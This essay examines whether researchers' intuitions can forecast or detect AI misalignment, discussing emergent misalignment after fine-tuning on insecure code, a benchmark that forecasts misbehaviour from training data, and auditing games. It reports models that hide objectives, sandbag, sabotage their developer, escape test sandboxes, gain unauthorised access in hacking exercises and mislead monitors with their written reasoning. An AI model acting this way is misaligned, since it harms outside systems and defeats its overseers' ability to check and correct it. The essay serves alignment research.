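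The training data consisted of about 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. After a single pass through this data, GPT-4o sometimes gave appalling answers to unrelated questions. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis and at other times Gandhi and Martin Luther King. It also gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers in thousands of samples.

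The team published the result in February 2025 and used the name emergent misalignment for what they found, which is that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. The usual headline figure, that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, comes from eight questions the team chose because they showed the bad behaviour most clearly. On a list of questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate of how often the model misbehaved.

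Evans was sceptical at first, because heavy fine-tuning on one narrow task can break a model, and a broken model gives random answers, some of them bad. The team therefore trained other models on altered versions of the data.

| Training data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Often misaligned |
| Secure code, written for almost identical requests | Misaligned 1% or 2% of the time at most |
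| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Mostly normal |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |
| Lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 | Misaligned only when question and answer resemble the training data in form |

In the third row, which matters most for predicting such effects, the code was still insecure, but the user had a good reason to want it, and the misalignment largely disappeared. Evans says some of it can remain under particular conditions. A researcher who judged the two datasets by the quality of the code would have expected them to have the same effect.

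### The survey

Before publishing, the team gave other researchers, including AI safety researchers, a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each one would be. The real results were hidden among other plausible ones. Respondents found the real ones highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. A follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, cites the survey as evidence of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding.

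The design was good, because respondents who don't know which results are real can't adjust their answers to fit. But it is hard to tell how far to rely on the survey. Evans called it a "little survey" when he spoke to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026, and he didn't say there or in his conversation with Filan how many people answered or what ratings they gave. Without the ratings, we can't tell whether respondents were surprised by these results in particular or by half the list.

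The survey also has a selection problem. The team asked about this result because it had surprised them, and nobody surveys researchers about the many fine-tuning runs that turn out as everyone expected. The survey therefore shows that researchers' shared intuition missed an important effect, but not how often that intuition is wrong. Wen and colleagues' test of method predictions had a similar limitation because they chose difficult pairs.

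Evans described another case in which researchers failed to predict the effect of training. Anthropic trains some models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that its staff can measure what the models are capable of. The training was meant only to stop the models refusing, but some of them turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, which the people using them internally had not realised.

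Evans told Filan he was also worried that nobody had run the experiment until his team stumbled on it, even though it was not difficult and models capable of showing the effect had existed for some time. One likely reason is that researchers never got the relevant feedback, since someone who trains a model to write code checks its code and has no reason to ask it about unrelated topics.

### Hindsight

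When the team announced the result, some people replied on social media that it was obvious. One argued that because the researchers had deliberately trained the model to undermine users in one area, it would naturally do so in others. Evans replied by citing the survey.

Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. In a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff, people who had been told how a historical episode ended judged that ending more likely than people who had not been told, and they believed they would have thought so without being told. So the people who said the result was obvious may well have been sincere. Once we know that the model praised Hitler, we easily think of an explanation and stop considering what else might have happened.

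Those other outcomes were quite plausible. One commentator admitted that he would have expected the model to get worse at everything and perhaps to volunteer hacking advice when someone showed it server code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of AI, said he would not have predicted the result. Another commentator had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb its other preferences in unpredictable ways, but he was also surprised. His prediction was correct, but he deserves little credit for it because many other results would also have fit.

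A prediction is only good evidence of skill if someone records it before the result is known and it is specific enough to fail. "This model, after training on this data, will give misaligned answers to at least 5% of these questions" is specific enough, whereas "Fine-tuning can have strange side effects" is almost impossible to get wrong. When the experiment is already finished, hiding the real results among plausible alternatives, as Betley and Evans's team did, is a useful substitute for recording predictions in advance, as long as the respondents have not heard about the experiment.

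### Models as players of characters

Some people who call the result predictable base this on a theory. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a language model trained to continue human text learns to imitate the many kinds of people who wrote it. In this theory, the helpful assistant that users talk to is one of these characters, and later training makes it the one the model usually plays. Fine-tuning then acts as evidence about which character is speaking.

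A toy calculation shows how this would produce emergent misalignment. Suppose the model starts with three candidate characters. A helpful assistant adds an unrequested security hole 1% of the time, while a generally malicious character and one who is malicious only in code both do so 90% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each character's starting probability by the probability that it would have written each example.

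| Character | Before training | After three insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 99% | 0.01% |
| Malicious in general | 0.99% | 99% |
| Malicious only in code | 0.01% | 1% |

More examples would never make the third character more likely relative to the second, because both explain the code equally well. The second starts out more likely because human writing contains far more people who are nasty in general than people who are kind and honest except when programming in Python. If the user asked for the insecure code, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the examples would not be evidence of malice, which matches the experiment with the security class.

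Evans's own explanation is very similar. He told Filan that the easiest way for the model to make insecure code more likely may be to make its assistant character more malicious. He suggested that the effect is far weaker than in the toy calculation because the coding examples look very different from ordinary conversation, so the model still uses its old character in most conversations. In line with this, the model misbehaved much more when the questions resembled its training data.

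The theory therefore explains the main findings well, but it is less clear that it predicted them. One supporter points to a warning, written more than a year before the discovery, that training on human approval would bring out the manipulative characters already present in a model. That is a real precedent, but it concerns a different kind of training and doesn't mention narrow training data affecting unrelated behaviour. The same supporter concedes that nobody guided by the theory ran the experiment first.

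The theory is also too flexible to give a definite forecast. An internet troll might add security holes without saying so, and would also give vile answers when asked about dinner guests. But a spy might add them too, and would behave perfectly everywhere else to protect his cover. So the theory could also have explained a model that misbehaved only in code. It gave researchers a good reason to run the experiment, but they couldn't have used it to predict the result.

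Researchers have since used the idea more successfully. Evans's team trained a model on 90 individually harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music, and the model took on his persona. The team would have had little reason to compile such a list unless it expected something like this, so at least one team seems to have learned from the first surprise. The example also shows that someone who checks training data one item at a time may miss warning signs that appear only in the dataset as a whole.

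### Forecasting misalignment from the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions to measure how predictable the effects of fine-tuning are in general, which a single surprising result can't show. Each question combines one of 17 models, one of 32 fine-tuning datasets and one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, deception or resisting shutdown. The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the dataset will make that misbehaviour meaningfully more common.

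The datasets come in three families:

- Ten contain 1,000 examples each of a single flaw in a single field, such as finance answers that hide uncertainty or business advice that flatters the user. Chen, Lee and colleagues kept only examples that an AI safety reviewer would not flag, so the flaws are subtle.
- Six contain ordinary factual questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law.
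- Sixteen are based on two real collections of training conversations. In most of these, between 10% and 50% of the examples are flawed ones that Chen, Lee and colleagues mixed in, and the rest are clean.

To get the answers, Chen, Lee and colleagues tested the models before and after training on 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour. Each question had four options, one of which was misaligned. In a sycophancy question, for example, a user suggests putting all his savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option congratulates him on his instinct. The model answered each question 20 times, and its score was the share of misaligned choices.

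An increase counted only if it passed two checks. It had to be statistically significant across the 200 questions, but that wasn't enough, because with so many questions a rise of half a percentage point can be significant. It also had to exceed the change that harmless training produces in the same model:

increase > μ + K·σ

μ is the average increase after training on the six ordinary factual datasets, σ is the standard deviation of those increases, and K is a multiplier set for each model so that harmless training rarely counts as a failure. For example, if harmless training raised a model's sycophancy by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K were 2, an increase would count as a failure only if it exceeded 1.3 points.

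The test covered 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets. Chen, Lee and colleagues' forecasting system had not learned from any of these models or datasets. The misbehaviour increased in 95 cases. The table below gives each forecaster's AUROC, which is the chance that it assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

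| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model to be trained, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| 17 leading language models, reading 100 examples | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| How often each misbehaviour appeared in past runs, and nothing else | 0.713 |
| Leading language models, shown how weaker models reacted to the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
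| Chen, Lee and colleagues' four-signal formula | 0.801 |

Most of the leading models did little better than chance, and all of them did worse than a simple record of which kinds of misbehaviour tend to appear. The best performer was a formula that combines four signals:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier training runs;
- how deliberately the dataset pushes a model towards this misbehaviour, as judged by language models that had sampled and searched all 1,000 examples;
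- the highest such rating the dataset received for any misbehaviour, which measures how corrupting it is overall;
- how often the model already chose the misaligned answer before training.

With the published weights, the formula predicts a probability of about 12% for a case that is average on all four signals. Raising the misbehaviour's track record by one standard deviation takes the probability to 27%. The two ratings of the dataset nearly always move together, and raising both by one standard deviation takes the probability to 48%. Changing the signal about the model itself barely affects it.

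Chen, Lee and colleagues also gave the four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, and let it combine them by its own judgment. The model ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did (0.785), but its probabilities were much less accurate. This fits Meehl's old finding about clinicians. People and language models may notice the right things and still weigh them less well than a simple formula does.

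### How regular the environment is

The formula's AUROC of 0.80 on models and data not used to develop it means that training data contains valid cues to how it will change a model's behaviour. By Kahneman and Klein's first condition, researchers could therefore in principle develop skill at this kind of prediction. The benchmark is good evidence that these effects are at least partly predictable, though the emergent misalignment survey might have left the opposite impression.

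But the score makes the formula look somewhat better than it is. Some kinds of misbehaviour appear much more often than others, and knowing which ones is enough to reach 0.713 without looking at the data. A developer more often wants to know which of several datasets will make a model sycophantic. Those frequencies are useless for that (0.500) because they are the same for every dataset. Adding how often the model misbehaved before training raises the score on this task to 0.70, and reading the data brings it to about 0.79.

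The estimate is also less certain than it would be with 426 unrelated test questions. The questions come from only nine datasets, six of them versions of the same collection of conversations. When Chen, Lee and colleagues divided the models and datasets at random 200 times, the score ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Even the bottom of that range is well above chance, but the difference between 0.80 and 0.76 is too small to mean much.

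A larger worry is that Chen, Lee and colleagues forecast changes in multiple-choice answers. In about 15% of the positive cases outside the harmless datasets, the change was below one percentage point. Removing these cases hardly affected the score, but a researcher who feels that a dataset is dangerous usually expects a larger change. They also used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, which reduced misaligned multiple-choice answers. But when they tested GPT-4.1 in long, open-ended conversations, they could not distinguish the benefit from zero. Forecasts that work for a test's answers may not work for behaviour that the test misses, which is part of the wider problem of detecting misalignment.

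Chen, Lee and colleagues did not test any human forecasters. They say the task calls for intuition, and they cite earlier research in which language models matched or beat people at forecasting. That research includes Wen and colleagues' study, whose comparison with people was too small to show much. We don't know whether an experienced alignment researcher would do as poorly on these questions as the leading models or as well as the formula.

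It would be fairly easy to find out, because Chen, Lee and colleagues have released the benchmark. Researchers could also practise on it by guessing and checking, as they could with pairs of methods. The results suggest that when they find one misbehaviour in the data, such as flattery, they should learn to worry about others too. The more strongly a dataset pushed towards any one misbehaviour, the more kinds of misbehaviour tended to increase after training (the correlation was 0.79).

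### From one model to another

Most researchers form their intuitions on the few models they have worked with, and the same data can affect another model quite differently. Evans told 80,000 Hours that weaker models, from OpenAI and from the open Qwen and Llama families, showed much less misalignment after his team trained them on the insecure code. He suspects that a model has to understand why the behaviour is bad, which means recognising the security hole, noticing that the user didn't ask for it and realising that the user could be harmed. Other datasets with more obvious flaws do cause emergent misalignment in weaker models.

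Evans recalled to Filan that the misalignment rate on the eight selected questions rose from about 20% in GPT-4o to around 60% in the newer GPT-4.1, though he was not sure of the exact figure. In a later talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, he also reported that emergent misalignment appears in models that have not yet been trained on human preferences, and that it persists in models trained to reason before answering. Someone whose intuitions came from GPT-4o would have expected too little misalignment from GPT-4.1 and too much from a small open model. Even training the same model on the same data several times gives somewhat different amounts of misalignment, so an intuition based on one run is unreliable even for that model.

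Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is in open models. One critic noted that Qwen2.5-32B trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time, and that follow-up work found 6%. He added that on the questions fixed in advance, even GPT-4o trained on that code gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time, about the same as a version trained to obey harmful requests (5.2%). Researchers got much higher rates from open models by training them on bad medical advice. The critic argued that this is weaker evidence because the test questions also ask for advice. The follow-up team replied that recommending murder or a pyramid scheme is a big jump from recommending the wrong vitamin.

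*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, appeared to develop emergent misalignment even after training on several harmless datasets. When people read its answers, they found that the standard method was counting several types of response that did not really show broad misalignment. This ambiguity makes it harder for researchers to learn from experience. Kahneman and Klein ask for unequivocal feedback, but two researchers who look at the same 5% misalignment rate can reasonably disagree about whether a prediction of emergent misalignment came true.

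The benchmark allows a rough estimate of how much an intuition from one model is worth on another. Chen, Lee and colleagues divided up the variation in whether misbehaviour increased:

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The kind of misbehaviour | 8% |
| The dataset, for each kind of misbehaviour | 33% |
| The model, for each kind of misbehaviour | 19% |
| The particular combination of model and dataset, plus noise | 40% |

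The second row is what a researcher can learn on one model and apply to others. Some of the last row is probably noise in the labels, but she could learn the rest only by training that model on that data.

Seeing what happened to other models still helps a lot. When Chen, Lee and colleagues showed language models how weaker models had responded to the same dataset, their prediction scores rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model, and adding more than about seven made no further difference. So a researcher with a hunch about a dataset could train one small model on it before committing to a larger run. Unwanted behaviour in the small model would be a useful warning, but the insecure code experiments suggest that its absence would be less reassuring, since the weaker models there hardly reacted.

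## Telling from tests whether a model is misaligned

Once developers have trained a model, they can test it instead of forecasting what it will do, but someone still has to interpret the results. An experienced researcher reads a few dozen of the model's answers, or an analysis of its internal activity, and senses that something is wrong or that all is well. Her employer may rely partly on that feeling when deciding whether to release the model or use it to help build the next one.

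Nobody has a list of which models are misaligned, so a researcher can't check her intuition about a model against one. She has to wait for events to show that she was wrong.

### How a wrong verdict comes to light

If a researcher feels reassured and her employer releases the model, any fault may appear only months later, in an unusual situation and in front of somebody else. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In its assessment, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

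If she instead feels alarmed, she will probe the model further, and almost any model does something odd if probed for long enough. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, describes a study of four models that researchers had made subtly misaligned through realistic training. A brief review found very worrying deception in all four. It also found worrying behaviour, though less of it, in all four comparison models, and Anthropic attributes this to how it had trained them. A researcher who suspects a healthy model will therefore often find something that seems to confirm her suspicion. If she finds nothing, she can still believe that the fault is well hidden.

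Researchers seldom hear that they were wrong about a model, or have to admit it, whether the tests reassured or alarmed them. This makes testing for misalignment what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment.

### Exercises with a planted flaw

When researchers have no known answer to check their conclusions against, they can create one with an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a particular flaw, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is.

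*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential test run at Anthropic. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to give answers that such a program would overrate, and not to reveal this. Four teams had three days to find anything concerning about the model and explain its cause. Three teams could examine the training data and the model's internal workings, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

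With only four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of talent. But the result is at least a reason to be wary of judging a model from conversation alone.

Other groups have since planted different flaws. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested an automated investigator that worked without human help. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues asked a team to find models that hid their abilities during tests (sandbagging). In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues gave one Anthropic researcher five models to audit, some of which had learned to sabotage the company. The largest collection is *AuditBench* (2026), for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in an open model, such as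 inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in four ways to get 56 models. Their investigator, an AI agent, had ten guesses per model and succeeded if one was correct.

| Planted flaw | Investigator | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden objective | Four human teams | Three days | Three teams found it |
| Ten odd behaviours | Automated agent alone | Not given | Found seven |
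| Hidden abilities, in two of five models | One team of three or four people | 160 person-hours, then 80 more | One of five models judged correctly, then two |
| Open sabotage, in three of five models | One researcher with an automated agent | Two hours | All five judged correctly |
| 14 behaviours across 56 models | AI agent, 16 attempts per model | 25,000 tokens of its own text | 35.5% success by chatting, 58.0% with the best extra tool |

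Success varies widely, and seems to depend more on the kind of flaw than on who investigates. The saboteurs did not try to hide, while the models in the sandbagging game came from a group whose job was to fool the investigators. The numbers are also small. Someone flipping a coin for each of five models would get all five right about 3% of the time, and one or none right about 19% of the time, so the sandbagging team may have done no worse than guessing.

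#### What the successful auditor did

The sabotage exercise is the best evidence here that an experienced reader can have skill. The auditor, Sam Bowman, does similar work in Anthropic's pre-release audits. An automated agent had produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model, with scores and a summary report. The report and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two clearly committed sabotage in some conversations, but the averages hid this because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. Bowman found the incriminating conversations by reading the highest-scoring ones. High scores for merely bizarre behaviour were a good place to look.

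He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Like Klein's fire commanders, he used his experience to decide where to look and then checked, finding concrete examples of sabotage that supported those numbers.

Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the test was fairly easy in one respect, because all three saboteurs sometimes misbehaved openly. They expect that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. An auditor might then have to compare its average performance across many tasks, since no single conversation would reveal the sabotage.

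#### What went wrong in the sandbagging game

In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' study, the investigators missed one sandbagging model but wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging. People usually worry more about missing a misaligned model than about accusing an honest one. The honest models had odd but harmless habits that looked suspicious. The investigators had trusted their reading of transcripts too much, and a method that examined the models' internal activity gave them conflicting signals.

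The team had practised in a trial game with simpler models and a limit of 40 person-hours. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts had mostly worked there, and the team had learned its results afterwards. That feedback was accurate, but the lesson the team drew from it did not hold in the harder game. After the final game, several other techniques looked promising, although Taylor and colleagues warn that finding them once the answers were known is weak evidence that the team could have won.

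They also found a method that relies less on judgment. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance. This sometimes improved honest models too, so it was an imperfect way to identify sandbagging models, but a developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to identify them.

### Whether the skill carries over to natural flaws

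When researchers plant a flaw in a model, the investigator commits to a verdict and soon learns whether it was right. Ordinary audits lack this feedback. If some of the models are harmless, she also learns when she has raised a false alarm. This comes close to the feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for.

Researchers have few such exercises to learn from, though. The human exercises in the table involved 11 models in all, divided among different people, and each person can play a game only once, because she then knows the answer. AuditBench's models are public, so researchers could practise on them, but they would soon know its 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, by contrast, made 896 attempts with each set of tools.

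It is also unclear how well the lessons would transfer to models that went wrong by accident. The agent's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which of their types of model most resembles an accidental case. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest, although the list of behaviours was the same. The researchers had refined the tools on models with the weaker kind of training against disclosure. On the hardest type, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone, and none of the twelve raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

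Planted flaws may be easier to find because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a natural flaw could be spread more widely. Researchers can also plant only the flaws they think of, and they can overlook some situations. Before the 2026 incidents, for example, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. However, Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that learned to sandbag on its own might reason about its strategy in writing, which could make it easier to catch than the models they trained to sandbag.

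Practice on planted flaws could also teach people to be alarmed too often. In the games above, two or three of every five models had planted flaws. Suppose that an investigator catches 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. If three models in five are misaligned, 87% of her alarms are correct. If only one in 50 is misaligned, 8% are. An investigator who learned from the games how much to trust her alarms would therefore trust them far too much in real work where misalignment is rare.

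The record is mixed. Anthropic's audit methods flagged all four models that had become misaligned through realistic training, which is about as close to a natural flaw as these exercises get. But Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged while staff were using early versions for their own work, and Anthropic admits it did not know how risky the model was when it first deployed it internally. It seems reasonable to expect practice on planted flaws to help with misbehaviour that is open and fairly frequent, but there is little reason yet to expect it to help with misbehaviour that is hidden or rare.

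### Why reassurance is weak evidence

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test may be caused by the test itself. Anthropic tried to measure this effect in Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising an evaluation. Some misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, rose modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic concludes that the overall risk from this source is low, but its main evidence is how the model behaved when staff used it for real work.

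Some remedies also hide a fault without removing it. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Owain Evans for 80,000 Hours, reports that Evans's team tried to remedy emergent misalignment by diluting the bad data with good data, retraining the model on good behaviour, or giving it an innocent reason for the bad examples. After each remedy, the model seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a question resembled the original training data.

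In one experiment, researchers trained a model mostly on normal recipes, but the seafood recipes contained something harmful. When they asked the model how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when they asked about doing so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A tester would have no reason to ask about the sea, and someone who had read a hundred of the model's other answers would be wrongly reassured.

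A clean sample can rule out little. If a fault appears in a share q of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations all look normal is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for a researcher who reads 50 answers and for an audit of 2,100 conversations in which somebody notices every instance of the fault.

| How often the fault appears | Chance that 50 answers all look normal | Chance that 2,100 conversations all look normal |
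|---|---|---|
| 6 in 100 | 5% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 81% |

Auditors improve these odds by choosing provocative situations, and the improvement may be large for faults that provocation brings out. Provocation won't help find a fault triggered by an innocent topic that nobody thought to mention. Evans stresses that rare faults still matter, because a billion people may use the same chatbot.

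Other faults, such as a subtle bias, show up only when a reader compares many answers to slightly different questions. Evans's team asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Each estimate would look reasonable by itself, but the estimates were lower when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic. They were not lower when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

Anthropic's report distinguishes misalignment that affects most of what a model does from misalignment confined to particular contexts, and says that its audits are better evidence about the first kind. Consistent with this, its audit failed to detect the misaligned model in its most recent exercise, although earlier exercises had gone well. A researcher's sense that a model is aligned probably has the same limits. It may be some evidence against the first kind of misalignment, but it is very weak evidence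 against the second. The absence of problems since a reassuring verdict is also weak evidence, because narrow misalignment could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Explanations that look right

Researchers also look inside models, hoping to avoid being misled by behaviour. But they then have to judge whether an explanation of the internals is true, and a false one can be very convincing.

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most when a neural network classified it, and an attractive map outlines the dog or the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network has learned. A map that explained the network's decision should then change completely. Some kinds of map did, but others, including a popular one called guided backpropagation,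 hardly changed. Those methods behaved much like a simple edge detector, and people had found their maps convincing because the edges belonged to the right object.

A similar problem has since appeared with language models. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into features that people can often name, such as "criticism of government". *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied them to language models with random weights and found features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

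Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, which makes their mistakes more persuasive. Evans told Qureshi that one such tool, the activation oracle, can recover information a model is hiding but also makes up explanations. Anthropic used a related tool in its investigation of the 2026 incidents, and warns that it can confabulate. Anthropic treats the tool's output as meaningful evidence when a second, cruder tool points to the same concept.

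Sheshadri and colleagues found that such errors can mislead an investigation. One of their tools adjusts a model's internals to make it more honest, but the adjusted models often claimed to be misaligned in ways they were not. The agent investigated these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. In other cases the agent misread accurate evidence. Reports on one model described its growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent took it for sycophancy.

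#### The model's own account

A model's written reasoning is the easiest explanation of its behavior to read, and it is sometimes very useful. Evans told 80,000 Hours that current models often write down their bad intentions, though not consistently, and that misaligned reasoning can also just look confusing. An incriminating passage is therefore fairly good evidence that a model is misaligned, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is aligned.

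Anthropic's July 2026 report on its incidents shows how experienced readers can misjudge why a model acted. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first reported that it appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed.

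In the longer investigation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment at which the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the original plan only when a message stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet. The model's stated belief therefore explained little of its behavior.

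These experiments follow the same logic as the test of saliency maps. The investigator changes a factor that is important according to an explanation and checks whether the result changes.

Written reasoning misled an automated monitor as well. When the monitor read the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. A human reader could similarly read what the model did before reading its explanation.

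Anthropic's researchers say they still trust a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions the most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. They also have good reason to be wary of the alternatives, which are sensitive to technical details. But reading transcripts builds skill only if readers find out when they have misread one. In the July case, they found out because the incident was serious enough to justify weeks of further work, which few transcripts get.

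### Models that change before anyone learns them

Researchers need time to learn even from good feedback, and the models they study keep changing. Shanteau found that experts judge best when the thing they judge stays the same. In a 2026 count by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the leading frontier model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. A researcher may work with fewer models than this suggests, since older ones remain in use and she may study only her own company's. But Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, roughly four times that median. By then the model involved was old, which Anthropic gives as one reason for having studied the incident in less depth.

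Successive models from the same developer can also differ a great deal. Anthropic measured how often its models tried to get out of a restricted test environment to finish a task. The rate fell from 56% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 48% for Opus 4.7 and 35% for Opus 4.8. It then rose to 59% for Mythos 5, which someone following the trend might not have expected, before falling to 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. Some of these differences may come from the test, since Anthropic doubts how well its simulations predict real behaviour.

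The kinds of misbehaviour change more slowly from one model to the next than their rates do. Anthropic traced the 2026 incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. It had described milder forms of both in reports on earlier models. So a researcher who has studied several generations may well know what to look for in the next one. She has much less basis for intuitions about how often it will occur, and would need to measure that for each new model.

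## Choosing which research project is worth doing

A researcher who picks the wrong project may lose a year, while one who misreads a model's transcripts may lose only a few weeks to a false lead. She also has to choose the project before she has any results. Researchers call the sense that guides such choices research taste. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks work internally (interpretability), describes it roughly as the ability to choose good problems to work on.

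Another interpretability researcher, who has mentored many newcomers, used the term "taste" more broadly in 2025. He applies it to any judgment in a project where there is no obvious way to find the right answer, such as which odd result to follow up, which experiment will settle a question and when to give up.

On this account, taste combines gut feeling with an explicit framework. The gut feeling is a quick sense that an idea is exciting or will waste time. The framework is knowledge a researcher can put into words, such as how language models work, what a technique can show and what other people have tried. Kahneman and Klein's test applies only to the gut feeling, because colleagues can check the reasons in the framework.

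### Why taste develops slowly

The same mentor sorts research skills by how long a person waits to find out whether she did well.

| Skill | Typical wait for feedback |
|---|---|
| Writing, running and debugging experiments | Minutes to hours |
| Deciding what to prioritise and when to change direction | Weeks |
| Coming up with good research ideas | Months |

A researcher meets Kahneman and Klein's condition about practice and feedback much more slowly when choosing projects than when debugging code every day. Olah points out that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on her taste each year. At three a year, she would have 30 after a decade, too few to tell moderate skill from luck.

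The table also shows how a researcher might become overconfident. She gets thousands of corrections on her experiments and learns to trust herself, but she gets no sign that this trust isn't justified when she chooses projects. Kahneman saw the same pattern in finance professionals.

The little feedback she gets is also hard to interpret. A project can fail because the idea was bad, because she made a mistake or because she gave up too early. She probably works harder on the projects she believes in, which makes them more likely to succeed whether or not her belief was sound. She learns nothing about the projects she turned down unless somebody else does them. A researcher who brainstorms a lot will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries, so Olah suggests that she watch for other people publishing them and compare the results with what she expected.

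What counts as success in alignment research is also unclear. A project may lead to a well-received paper without making any AI system safer, and researchers may not know for years whether it improved safety.

### Mentors as a source of feedback

The case for trusting taste rests partly on the experience of people who have long relied on it. The mentor who ranked the skills says that his gut recommendations have a decent hit rate, and that experienced researchers' intuitions are often excellent, though not flawless. This is plausible, but he gives no figures. A fair count would include the ideas he advised against. His students may also have put more work into the ideas he liked, which could inflate his hit rate.

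He and Olah both think a beginner can learn faster by borrowing an experienced person's judgment. He advises guessing what a mentor will say before asking. Olah's first exercise is to write a list of research ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each one from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. A student who combined the two could get dozens of ratings in an afternoon, and she would have to commit to each guess before learning the answer, which readers of published papers seldom do.

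However, the rating measures only whether she agrees with her mentor. Suppose she learns to predict his verdict on a project 90% of the time, and is no more likely to disagree with him when he is wrong than when he is right. If he is right about 60% of projects, she will be right about 58% of them (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). If he is right about 80%, she will be right about 74%. This practice can make her nearly as accurate as he is but not more accurate, and neither of them can learn from it how accurate he is.

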